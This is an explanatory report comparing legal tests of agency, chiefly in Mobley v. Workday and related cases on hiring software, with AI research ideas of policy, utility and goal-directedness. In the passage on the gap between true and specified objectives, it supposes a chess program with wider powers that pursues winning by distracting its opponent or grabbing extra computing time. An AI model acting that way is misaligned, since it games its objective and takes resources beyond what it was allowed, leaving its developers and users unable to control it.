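# Legal Tests for Software Agency Compared with Technical Measures of Goal-Directedness

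## What "agent" means in law and in AI research

"Agent" is a technical term in both law and artificial intelligence research, but its meaning differs between them. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, under that person's control, and can create rights and debts for them. In AI research, an agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, usually in pursuit of some objective. Software companies use the word in their own way, to sell "AI agents" that book travel, write code or deal with customers. Judges increasingly have to decide whether such software, or the company that supplies it, has acted as an agent in the legal sense, while researchers are trying to measure how far a program's behaviour is organised around goals.

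### The legal vocabulary

The usual starting point in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a systematic statement of rules that courts had developed case by case. Judges treat it as an authority, although it is not legislation. Under its section 1.01, agency arises when one person, the principal, "manifests assent" that another will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other person agrees. That other person is the agent, called the "legal agent" in this report wherever software is also under discussion. Companies count as persons, so they can be principals or agents. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty.

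The principal and the agent must both assent, but they generally don't need a contract or a signed document. The name they give their relationship doesn't determine whether it is an agency. Deborah DeMott, the Duke law professor who was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that a clause disclaiming agency has no effect if the rest of the agreement sets up the essential structure of an agency relationship.

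A legal agent must do everything within the relationship for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a buyer whom a principal sends to get 100 widgets for $10,000. The buyer finds them for $9,000. A trader dealing on their own account could keep the difference, but a legal agent may not.

The right of control is the principal's power to give instructions during the arrangement and to end it, whether or not the principal ever uses that power. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* discusses *Batzel v. Smith*, a 2003 federal appeal in which the court decided one part of the case on the absence of this right. A woman sued a website's operator and its commercial sponsor over a message on the site asserting that she owned looted paintings. The sponsor had paid the operator $8,000 and presumably hoped to gain by it, but the sponsorship agreement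 gave the sponsor no say over what the operator published. The operator was therefore not the sponsor's legal agent, and the sponsor was not liable for the operator's conduct.

The label "agent" therefore has important legal consequences, which a 2025 University of Oxford law blog post summarizing DeMott's work divides into two kinds. Inward-looking consequences are the duties that the principal and the legal agent owe each other, while outward-looking ones concern the third parties with whom the legal agent deals. In practice, people go to court over whom a contract binds and who has to pay.

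A legal agent can bind the principal to a contract that the principal has never seen. The agent has *actual authority* to do this if the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. The agent has *apparent authority* if the third party reasonably believes that the agent is authorized and can trace that belief to something the principal did. Failing to trace the belief to the principal can defeat a claim, as in a 2006 case that DeMott describes. A railway company sold scrap railcars to a man who wrote from an e-mail address at a firm called Recovery Express. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the railway sued the firm. The railway lost because, the court reasoned, giving someone an e-mail address does not indicate to others that he may buy railcars for the firm.

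In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant whose boss says only that a document must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier although others charge $100 and $75. The choice probably falls within the assistant's implied authority, given the urgency and the lack of instructions, so the boss must reimburse it. If the boss had set a $100 limit, the assistant would owe the extra $50. A different rule covers injuries to outsiders, under which an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. For this purpose, the Restatement counts a legal agent as an employee only if the principal directs, or has the right to direct, how the agent does the work.

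### Three legal questions about software

Disputes about software raise three questions that people often confuse but that need separate answers: whether the vendor is its customer's legal agent, whether the program can be a legal agent, and whose act the program's output counts as.

A software vendor is usually a company, and a company can be a legal agent. Whether it is the deployer's agent depends on whether it has agreed to act for the deployer (the company or person that puts the software to use) and under the deployer's control, or has merely supplied a product. Some statutes impose liability on "agents" without fully adopting the common-law definition, and DeMott notes that courts then look to the statute's structure and purpose. In *Segal v. Genitrix* (2017), an investor had power to act as a company's legal agent for one narrow purpose, enforcing an employment agreement. The Massachusetts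 court still held that the investor was not one of the "agents having the management" of the company, whom the state's wage law makes liable for unpaid wages. The lawsuit over hiring software from the company Workday raises a similar question under anti-discrimination law.

A program cannot be an agent at common law, because Section 1.01 describes agency as a relationship between two persons and a program is not a person. The bar has little to do with ability. DeMott points out that a child can serve as a legal agent, and can even bind an adult principal to a contract that would not bind the child. A program cannot hold rights or owe obligations, and around 2006 DeMott classed it with the typewriter, the calculator and the fax machine as an instrument of whoever uses it. DeMott has kept this view since language models arrived. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) reviews a new article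 in which DeMott describes such systems as an instrumentality that a developer creates and a user deploys, and the legal agent of neither. Mik adds the practical reason that a legal agent must have assets of its own, because it is liable for losses that it causes.

Legislatures could grant software legal personality, as they have to companies. Samir Chopra and Laurence White concluded in a 2011 book, cited by Desai and Riedl, that the law would need to do this as programs became more independent. A later article, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Non-human legal persons, including the Roman *universitas*, corporations and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. If software were made a legal person with no such human behind it,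 a court would have nobody to question.

Even if a program is only a tool, someone has to decide whose act its output is. Since 2000, the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* has provided that a contract does not fail merely because "electronic agents" took part in making it, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The provision does not define when an action is attributable, which leaves that question to other law.

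In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered whether an airline was liable after its chatbot told a customer about a discount that the airline then refused to give. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces the passage in which the tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, for which the airline was responsible. The tribunal could therefore attribute the chatbot's output to the airline, even though the program was nobody's legal agent, without examining the airline's relations with whoever had built it.

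Calling software a tool can expose its user to more liability than calling it a legal agent would. An employer may escape liability when an employee goes off on a personal errand, which lawyers call a frolic. According to DeMott's early article, the user of a malfunctioning program has no such defence, even if neither the user nor the designer foresaw the malfunction. In the 2026 article, DeMott suggests that apparent authority could also help to hold people liable when they present a tool to outsiders as if it had authority. Mik doubts this, because the doctrine requires a third party who believes there are two entities, and someone who deals with a bot on Amazon's site may well see only Amazon.

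The developer's share of responsibility is less settled. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort law, observes that harm may come about in a way that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. It proposes keeping ordinary product-defect rules for cases where the AI is used purely as a tool and treating other kinds of interaction differently.

### The vocabulary of AI research

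Riedl and Desai mention a real case in which a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A similar example with invented numbers can introduce the technical terms. Suppose a program can buy eggs today for $31, buy them tomorrow for $6, or buy nothing.

The program's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. "Buy from the first shop on the list" is a policy. A policy may also involve chance, as in "buy from the cheapest shop nine times in ten, and from a random one otherwise". Riedl and Desai use a similar term, "agent function", for the mapping from what a system perceives to what it does. A policy completely describes the program's behavior without specifying a goal.

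A *utility function* represents goals by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. One utility function might give credit only for getting the eggs the same day. Another might describe a shopper who values the eggs at $10 and would pay $1 to avoid a day's wait.

| Action | Utility if only same-day eggs count | Utility for the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $31, eggs today | 1 | 10 − 31 = −21 |
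| Pay $6, eggs tomorrow | 0 | 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 |

When outcomes are uncertain, the standard approach weights each utility by its probability and picks the action with the highest total:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

If the same-day delivery fails one time in five, at no charge, its expected utility under the first function is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This is still higher than that of the alternatives, so a program that maximises this function buys the $31 eggs. Desai and Riedl take their account of the "rational agent" from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Such an agent selects the action with the best expected score on its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. The utility function may come from the developer,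 the user or both. It need not be written in the program, because an observer can also propose one and check whether it fits the program's choices.

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome. Suppose two programs have each bought the $31 eggs, one because it always clicks the top listing and the other because it looks for whatever will get eggs to the door today. If dish soap moves to the top of the page, the first program buys soap, while the second still finds the eggs. If that shop has run out, the second program tries another. It is more goal-directed because it changes what it does to reach the same result. A program that tried three shops and then gave up would fall somewhere in between. A related idea in philosophy is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a method of predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs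 and desires to it.

*Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. The program that seeks same-day eggs at any price is misaligned with the shopper in the table. The program that clicks the top listing wastes just as much money, but it is hard to say that it pursues any goal. A third program might share the shopper's preferences exactly but misread $31 as $3.10, which would be an error. An observer who sees only one overpriced carton cannot tell which program bought it.

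Desai and Riedl trace the problem to the gap between a programmer's "true preferences" and the objective the programmer manages to specify. In chess, the gap can almost disappear if the program can perceive only the board and make only legal moves. With wider powers, the same program might pursue its given objective of winning by distracting its opponent or grabbing extra computing time.

### "AI agent" as a product label

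The commercial use of "agent" doesn't exactly match either the legal or the AI research meaning. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls a language model a "copilot" that produces content on request and an AI agent an "autopilot" that plans and acts. An early example of an AI agent was OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which typed, clicked and scrolled through a web browser to order groceries or book flights. Kolt also considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction sets a target but leaves nearly everything else open, including which methods are acceptable and when the software should check with the user.

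There is little agreement beyond this rough picture. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition and notes that the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition describes language models that direct their own processes, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". Neither company was drafting a legal document, but to a lawyer OpenAI's phrase sounds like agency and Anthropic's sounds like the opposite, because section 1.01 gives control to the principal. Lassiter and Bent sort research on these systems under five headings: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Goal-directedness is only one of the five, so a product can be called an agent largely because of the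 others.

The federal definition of "electronic agent" in the U.S. Code is broader still. It covers a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to records without an individual's review at the time. An online checkout that confirms every order at a fixed price would qualify. The same section separately defines "person" as an individual, a company or another legal or commercial entity, and does not list software.

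### A relation and a way of behaving

Both fields face the problem that no one can write instructions covering every situation. Courts fill the gaps by asking what the legal agent could reasonably have believed the principal wanted. Developers try to fill them by training systems to act in line with human values, which Desai and Riedl compare to implied authority. Desai and Riedl also find that the standard technical model lacks some elements of agency law, most importantly the third party, who needs to know whom they are dealing with and whom they can sue.

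Legal agency is a relation between parties that courts use to allocate responsibility, such as who owes money or must honour a contract, whereas goal-directedness is a feature of a system's behaviour that researchers use to predict what it will do next, especially in situations where nobody has yet observed it. Either can change while the other stays the same. If a shop assistant resigns on Friday but goes on serving customers in the same way on Saturday, their actual authority is gone even though their behaviour hasn't changed. If a vendor replaces the model inside its software, the new version may pursue quite different outcomes under the same contract. Either can also exist without the other. A chess program can be strongly goal-directed without representing anyone, and a clerk who only reads from a script can still bind an employer.

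## Taking over a function that people performed

One test of whether a software vendor is its customer's legal agent is what work the customer has delegated to it. An employer that lets an outside company choose whom to interview has handed over part of its own job, and the outside company may then be liable as if it were the employer. American courts developed this test for pension administrators and personnel boards. Its most important application to software so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit filed in a California federal court in 2023 and still pending.

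### The complaint against Workday

Workday rents human-resources software to employers. A job advertisement may take applicants to a Workday page within the employer's website, where they upload a résumé and sometimes take a Workday-branded personality test. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs this way since 2017 and got none of them. One was at Hewlett Packard, and its listed qualifications mirrored those of the job he was already doing there as a contractor. He sued Workday under the three main federal employment discrimination statutes, which cover race, age and disability.

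The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint because it lacked detail, as Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) explains. Mobley had called Workday an "employment agency" without saying much about how it helped to recruit or select anyone. He had also not alleged whether the tools screened people on the employer's criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture of the two. The court let him try again and add the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The question of whose criteria the tools applied became central to the later rulings.

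### The July 2024 order, step by step

Mobley filed an amended complaint in February 2024, and Workday again asked the court to dismiss it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the motion that July (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). A judge deciding a motion to dismiss hears no evidence, but takes the complaint's factual allegations as true and asks whether they would plausibly make the defendant liable. The order's description of what Workday's software does is therefore Mobley's account, and Judge Lin did not find that the software had rejected him or anyone else.

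Her reasoning starts from the definition of "employer". All three statutes forbid discrimination by an employer and define the term to include "any agent" of an employer, so on a plain reading, an employer's agent can break the law in its own right.

She then turned to precedent. In *Manhart* (1978), a case about a city department that made women pay more than men into its pension fund, the Supreme Court remarked in a footnote that an employer cannot "avoid his responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programs to corporate shells". *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984), from the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, supplied the working test, under which a third party counts as an employer when the real employer has delegated to it functions that employers traditionally exercise, "such as hiring or firing". In *Spirt* (1982), the Second Circuit applied the same idea to an outside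 company that ran a retirement plan using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The company was liable as the employer's agent because the employer had delegated its responsibility for benefits. Neither appeals court's rulings bind a judge in California, and the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings do, had not decided the point.

Workday relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold individual supervisors liable as their employer's agents. Judge Lin ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late, but she addressed it anyway. The judges in *Miller* had wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, a concern that didn't apply to Workday. They had also thought a second defendant unnecessary because employers closely control their supervisors, but nobody alleged that Workday's customers had that kind of control over its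 tools.

Workday also argued that holding agents liable would make the separate rules on employment agencies pointless. Judge Lin replied that agents and employment agencies perform different functions, because an employment agency finds candidates for an employer. Mobley had found the vacancies himself and encountered Workday only when he applied, so she dismissed his employment-agency claim for good but let the agent claim proceed.

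A hypothetical from the hearing gives the policy reason. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that drops every graduate of a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it have no idea. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent either, it seemed that nobody would be. (Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination failed, because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.)

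Under the resulting rule, a third-party agent may be liable as an employer if it "has been delegated functions traditionally exercised by an employer". Judge Lin found such delegation in several of Mobley's allegations. Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". The complaint described the software as taking part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others, and so "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". Mobley also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection email at 1:50. Judge Lin thought it plausible to infer from messages like this that the decision was automated.

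The timestamp is reasonable evidence that software acted, because a recruiter is unlikely to have read an application at that hour. It does not show whose criteria the software applied, because an employer can set a simple cut-off of its own, such as a required licence, and have the software enforce it at any time of night.

### Function, not manner

Workday defended itself partly on the ground that it was a software vendor. Judge Lin answered that nothing in the statutes or the cases distinguishes delegating a function to an automated system from delegating it to a person. She wrote that courts had looked at the function and "not the manner in which the agent carries out the delegated function". In *Spirt*, the judges never asked whether the pension company's staff or a machine had done the calculations. If the distinction mattered, the pension company could have escaped liability by selling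 the employer an automated system designed to pay women less.

Judge Lin wrote in the order that "[d]rawing an artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" would "potentially gut" the discrimination laws. She was describing the consequences of a legal rule. A misquotation circulating online gives the order's holding as "There is no meaningful distinction between 'software decisionmakers' and 'human decisionmakers'." That version sounds like a finding that software and people make decisions in the same way, a question that was not before her and that she did not consider.

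She also limited this reasoning, which might otherwise make an agent of every vendor whose software a personnel office uses. If an employer sorts workers by birthdate in a spreadsheet and then excludes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's vendor is not its agent, because the program is "not participating in the determination of which employees to hire". Nor is an email provider the employer's agent because the employer uses its service to send rejections. Workday differed because its tools allegedly rejected some candidates at the screening stage and recommended others for the next stage.

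The legal agent is Workday, the company. In the district court's 2024 order, Judge Lin concluded that "Workday is an agent of its client-employers". The order's wording can mislead because she also wrote of employers delegating functions to Workday's "algorithmic decision-making tools" and at one point of "an automated agent". The software matters as evidence of what the employers had delegated to the company. Judge Lin was addressing agency under three statutes and did not go through the Restatement's requirements of mutual assent and control. A company that qualifies under her test might therefore not be a common-law agent able to sign contracts for its customers.

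### The case since 2024

In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed for a nationwide group. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged forty or over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that the group had no members, because its software recommends nobody and cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer. Judge Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job posting and reports the fit to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley's theory was that the AI participates in the decision, "a concept that is broader than auto-rejections", so an applicant with a "low" score could belong to the group even if a recruiter made the final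 choice.

That noticeably broadens the function at issue. The 2024 order mostly concerned rejecting candidates and moving them forward, while a year later scoring them for someone else's use could be enough. The spreadsheet limit still applied, though, so the group excludes applicants whom the software screened only on criteria that the employer alone had selected, even if Workday's platform did the screening. The ruling's practical effect was also modest. It let the plaintiffs notify possible members, on a standard not much stricter than the one for a motion to dismiss, and left Workday free to challenge the group later with evidence.

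California, meanwhile, had put the function test into its employment rules. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 1, 2025, define an employer's agent as any person who acts for the employer, even indirectly, in carrying out one of the employer's traditional functions or in some other activity that the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act regulates. Examples include recruiting, screening, hiring, promotion and decisions about pay, benefits or leave. The definition expressly includes a person who does these things wholly or partly through an automated decision system. It therefore adopts Judge Lin's point about function and manner, and it distinguishes the company from the program more clearly than her order did, because it refers to a "person" who acts through a system.

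The plaintiffs added claims under the same California act. Judge Lin dismissed some of them in March 2026 because the complaint did not tie the alleged wrong to California, and allowed the corrected versions on June 22. Workday argued that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she responded by relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision about a company that medically screened job applicants for employers. Under *Raines*, an agent is directly liable for its "own engagement" in regulated activities on an employer's behalf. The allegation that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters was enough to connect the claims to the state, even for plaintiffs who live elsewhere.

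After the June ruling, a Workday spokesperson told HR Dive that the claims were false, that the company's tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and that customers keep full control of hiring. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a separate question to the Ninth Circuit, whether job applicants can bring this kind of age claim.

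On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only one job at a time. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on. Of the employers the plaintiffs applied to, 112 had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 had not, but Workday says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and lack of replies from both groups.

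If that last comparison holds up, it is a problem for the plaintiffs, although it bears more on whether the software caused the rejections than on whether employers had delegated anything. The claim that recruiters made every decision bears directly on delegation. An employer that turned on the scoring but never looked at the scores delegated very little, regardless of how the product was advertised. These are one side's arguments, and the court will hear them on March 9, 2027.

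The plaintiffs will have to make their case without some of the most useful evidence. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. That data belongs to the employers, and Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing the accounts that hold it. The court also treated Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match as privileged, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

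### Lawyers' work and doctors' work

Courts had faced similar questions about software in fields other than hiring well before *Mobley*. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Reynoso* (2007) concerned Frankfort Digital Services, a company owned by a non-lawyer that sold access to a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. *Can Software Be a Bankruptcy Petition Preparer?* (Szaniawski, 2009) recounts that customers got browser-based software for the forms and guides that promised advice on bankruptcy law. Jayson Reynoso used one of the company's sites before he filed for bankruptcy, and the federal official who supervises such cases took the company to court.

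The Ninth Circuit held that the seller was a "bankruptcy petition preparer", a non-lawyer who prepares bankruptcy documents for money and must follow special rules, and that it had practised law without a licence. Besides entering the customer's answers, the software worked out which schedule each item belonged in, chose which property the debtor would claim as exempt from creditors and supplied the legal citations. A person who did that for a client would be giving legal advice, and the court did not view the work differently because it was automated. To support its finding that the seller was a preparer, the court cited an Idaho bankruptcy case about a franchisor that prepared papers from information its franchisees had collected. The franchisor counted as a preparer although it never met the customers, and a company that deals with people only through a website is in roughly the same position.

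*Reynoso* supports the idea that function matters more than manner, but nobody argued that Frankfort was Reynoso's legal agent. The case therefore shows how a court identifies a human function, not that taking one over creates an agency. Other facts also counted. Goldman, in *Bankruptcy Expert System is Practice of Law*, remarks that "every little fact matters" in such cases and quotes the site's boast that its program "is an expert system and knows the law". A seller with a plainer program and plainer advertising might have fared better. Blackman (2012), in *When does software engage in the unauthorized practice of law?*, summarises the result as a finding that the software had practised law, but the judgment was against the seller.

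The Second Circuit's 2015 decision in *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom, LLP* appears to point the other way. David Lola, a lawyer who reviewed documents on contract for the law firm Skadden, wanted overtime pay, which federal law denies to people who are practising law. The trial judge held that Lola was practising law as North Carolina defines it and dismissed the claim, but the appeals court revived it. Lola alleged that he had only sorted documents into categories using criteria that other people had developed. In a passage that Courthouse News reproduces, the court said that, on a fair reading of his allegations, he had "provided services that a machine could have provided".

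The best-known proposition from *Lola v. Skadden* is that work a machine could do entirely is not the practice of law. *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession*, by Simon, Lindsay and colleagues, treats this as a rule the Second Circuit laid down, but the opinion only reports that the parties agreed to it at oral argument. The case is also weak support for a general rule because the judges took Lola's allegations as true, as Judge Lin later did with Mobley's, and sent the case back without finding what Lola's work had involved.

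A general rule that work a machine can do is not legal work would be strange. Each time software improved, another piece of legal work would stop counting as legal work, and Frankfort, the seller in *Reynoso*, could have defended itself by pointing out how well its program performed. Applied to hiring, the same logic would mean that an employer stops exercising an employer's function once a program can screen applicants unaided, which is the result Judge Lin called startling. *Lola* and *Reynoso* are easier to reconcile if "a machine" in *Lola* is shorthand for work that needs no legal judgment. Lola allegedly applied other people's categories, whereas Frankfort's program chose exemptions for a particular debtor.

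The litigation against the insurer UnitedHealth shows that how a job is done can matter. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of doctors when deciding to stop paying for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but it let the claims for breach of contract and of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. A court could compare that promise with what the company did without deciding whether any particular patient was entitled to care.

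In *Mobley*, by contrast, no one had promised applicants that a person would read their résumés. UnitedHealth's members say they were promised a doctor, so an algorithm that made equally good decisions could still breach the contract. Their lawsuit also doesn't depend on anyone being a legal agent. Reviewing insurance claims was the insurer's job both before and after it adopted the algorithm, and the insurer is responsible for its own promise. Software can therefore create liability by taking over a human function without making anyone a legal agent.

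### Why history is an awkward guide

The words "traditionally exercised" limit the test to functions that people performed in the past. A program might monitor the tone of every call an employee makes and predict who will resign within the month. No employer ever paid someone to do this, so the vendor could argue that the program has taken over no traditional function, even if managers use its list to decide whom to pass over for promotion. A plaintiff would reply that the function is "evaluating employees", which employers have always done. Both descriptions are accurate, and the test doesn't specify which to use. California's definition partly avoids the problem because its second branch covers any activity that the state's act regulates, whether or not employers used to perform it.

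Another objection is that the test does not show how the software works. Suppose one vendor's program rejects four applicants in five at random, while another's has learned to select people who will stay in the job for years. Employers have delegated the same function to both vendors, so the test gives the same result for both. But the two programs would respond very differently to an unusual résumé or a change in the labour market. If the second program began to favour people with few other options because they stay longest, a judge applying the test would have no reason to notice.

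The test is meant to ignore how a program makes its decisions. An applicant whom a program rejects because of age has lost the same chance whether the program used a trained model, a list of rules or a random number, and the statutes exist to protect that chance. A rule that depended on the mechanism would encourage vendors to pick whichever mechanism escaped it. It would also be hard to apply. Mobley got past the motion to dismiss with website copy, a pattern of rejections and the times on some emails, and he could not have described how Workday's models worked at that point. The test seems right for deciding who should be held responsible for a rejection, but it doesn't help predict what the software will do next.

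Whether people once performed a function does not explain Judge Lin's own examples, however. Before spreadsheets, personnel clerks sorted files by date of birth, and before email they typed and posted rejection letters. Employers traditionally exercised those functions too, and software has taken them over completely. The spreadsheet and email vendors do not count as agents because their programs have no part in choosing who gets the job. To distinguish them from Workday, a court has to ask how much of the choice the software makes.

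## Discretion: how much of the decision the software makes

Discretion is the choice that someone's instructions leave open. An employer who tells a program to reject every applicant without a nursing licence leaves it no choice, but a request for the twenty best nurses leaves it nearly the whole decision. The relevant instructions are the deployer's, because almost any program follows its own code exactly and would have no discretion if measured against that code. If an employer asks for good candidates and the vendor's model ranks them by a pattern that nobody at the employer has seen, the vendor and its software have made a choice that the employer left open.

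A program's complexity and speed are poor guides to how much discretion it has. A payroll program may apply thousands of tax rules and still have only one correct answer for each payslip, whereas a one-line program that picks at random between two equally good finalists makes a choice the employer didn't make. Software can also check a licence just as fast as it can judge who would make a good nurse.

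### Rote application and taking part

In *Mobley*, Judge Lin's July 2024 order contrasted software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" with software that takes part in the decision. The licence check is clearly rote. Many hiring criteria are harder to classify because they need interpretation. If an employer asks for five years of relevant experience, the program has to decide whether running a restaurant is relevant to running a hotel, and so it supplies much of the criterion's content.

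Workday's Candidate Skills Match, which rates how well an applicant fits a job posting, works this way. The employer wrote the posting, but a posting doesn't usually specify how close "customer support" is to "client services", or whether an applicant with five of six listed skills is a "good" match or only a "fair" one, so those answers have to come from somewhere else.

Another alleged feature is harder to classify. According to Judge Lin's May 2025 order, Mobley claims that the Workday Assessment Connector can detect that an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday told the court, without offering evidence, that the connector only links employers to other companies' AI features. If Mobley is right, the software copies preferences that nobody at the employer ever stated. That probably counts as taking part in the decision, because Judge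 Lin referred to criteria that employers "set forth", and software that has to infer a criterion can infer the wrong one. For example, fifty past hires might fit both "prefers graduates of local colleges" and "prefers people under thirty".

### Chang's scale of decisional weight

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) turns Judge Lin's two-way distinction into a scale. Chang, a research fellow at New York University's U.S.-Asia Law Institute, argues that the boundary between a legal agent and a mere supplier of tools depends on decisional weight, meaning the software's share in determining the final decision, regardless of the formal rules.

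Software has the most discretion when it rejects applicants before anyone at the employer sees their files, and its vendor is then the employer's agent. Chang treats software the same way when recruiters may reject its recommendations but almost never do, since their freedom to reject them makes no practical difference. If recruiters treat the recommendation as one input among several, the vendor is not an agent. A database of candidates with no scoring or filtering has no weight in the decision.

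Much of the dispute with Workday concerns the middle of this scale. HiredScore, which Workday acquired in 2024, produces recommendations that recruiters review later. In July 2025 Judge Lin extended the age-discrimination group to cover two HiredScore features, over Workday's objection that they were a separate product built on separate technology. Chang reports that Workday could exclude a customer only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI features to score or screen candidates.

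That is a much lower bar than Chang's. Judge Lin had already written in May that the central issue was common to the whole group "regardless of the degree to which particular employers place weight on those recommendations". The alleged harm was having to compete on unequal footing. An employer that looked at the scores but mostly ignored them would therefore stay in the case at this preliminary stage, though under Chang's test Workday would not be that employer's agent.

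Chang says that decisional weight is a matter of degree, but a company either is a legal agent or isn't. A court would therefore need a cut-off, and Chang doesn't propose a figure. For plaintiffs who have not yet seen the employer's records, Chang suggests two kinds of public evidence: advertising that promises to cut recruiters' screening time by a stated percentage, and statistics showing that applicants below a certain score never get interviews. The statistics seem much stronger, because a product could cut screening time just by putting every résumé into the same format.

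Chang also argues that a recruiter's final say does not rule out agency where a biased recommendation causes the rejection. He relies partly on *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that a biased subordinate's act can be a proximate cause of a dismissal even when a manager exercises their own judgment. The case shows that a recommendation can cause harm even if a person approves it, but not that whoever made the recommendation was the employer's agent. A former boss's malicious reference can keep someone from getting a job, for example, but the former boss is not acting for the prospective employer.

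Three further examples show the limits of Chang's framework. In the first, a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. If an employer runs the model itself, Chang sees no agency relationship between the two, because they never agreed that the publisher would act for the employer. The employer is liable. If a vendor instead ran the model for the employer under contract, the vendor might well be an agent, even if the model rejected the same people. Decisional weight therefore cannot establish agency without some relationship between the parties.

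The second is *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a California suit from January 2026 over another company's hiring software. The plaintiffs relied on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar state statute instead of an agency theory. Chang links this choice to Eightfold's place on the scale, since its software only gives recommendations to a human recruiter. That may be part of the explanation, but lawyers choose statutes for many reasons, and no court has ruled that Eightfold's software had too little influence on hiring decisions to make it an agent.

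The third is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia court decided in OpenAI's favour in May 2025. A journalist asked ChatGPT a question and recognised within about an hour and a half that the answer was false. In Chang's view, the journalist remained the decision-maker and OpenAI took over none of the journalist's functions. This is Chang's interpretation of a case about defamation, but it is a useful example of software that produced an elaborate answer without affecting what its user ultimately believed.

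### Credit scores and hotel prices

How much a score counts also matters in European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether a company that only calculates a score can be making such a decision.

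A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which factors it used and how it weighted them. It also argued that its business partners made the actual decisions. Workday makes a similar argument about recruiters.

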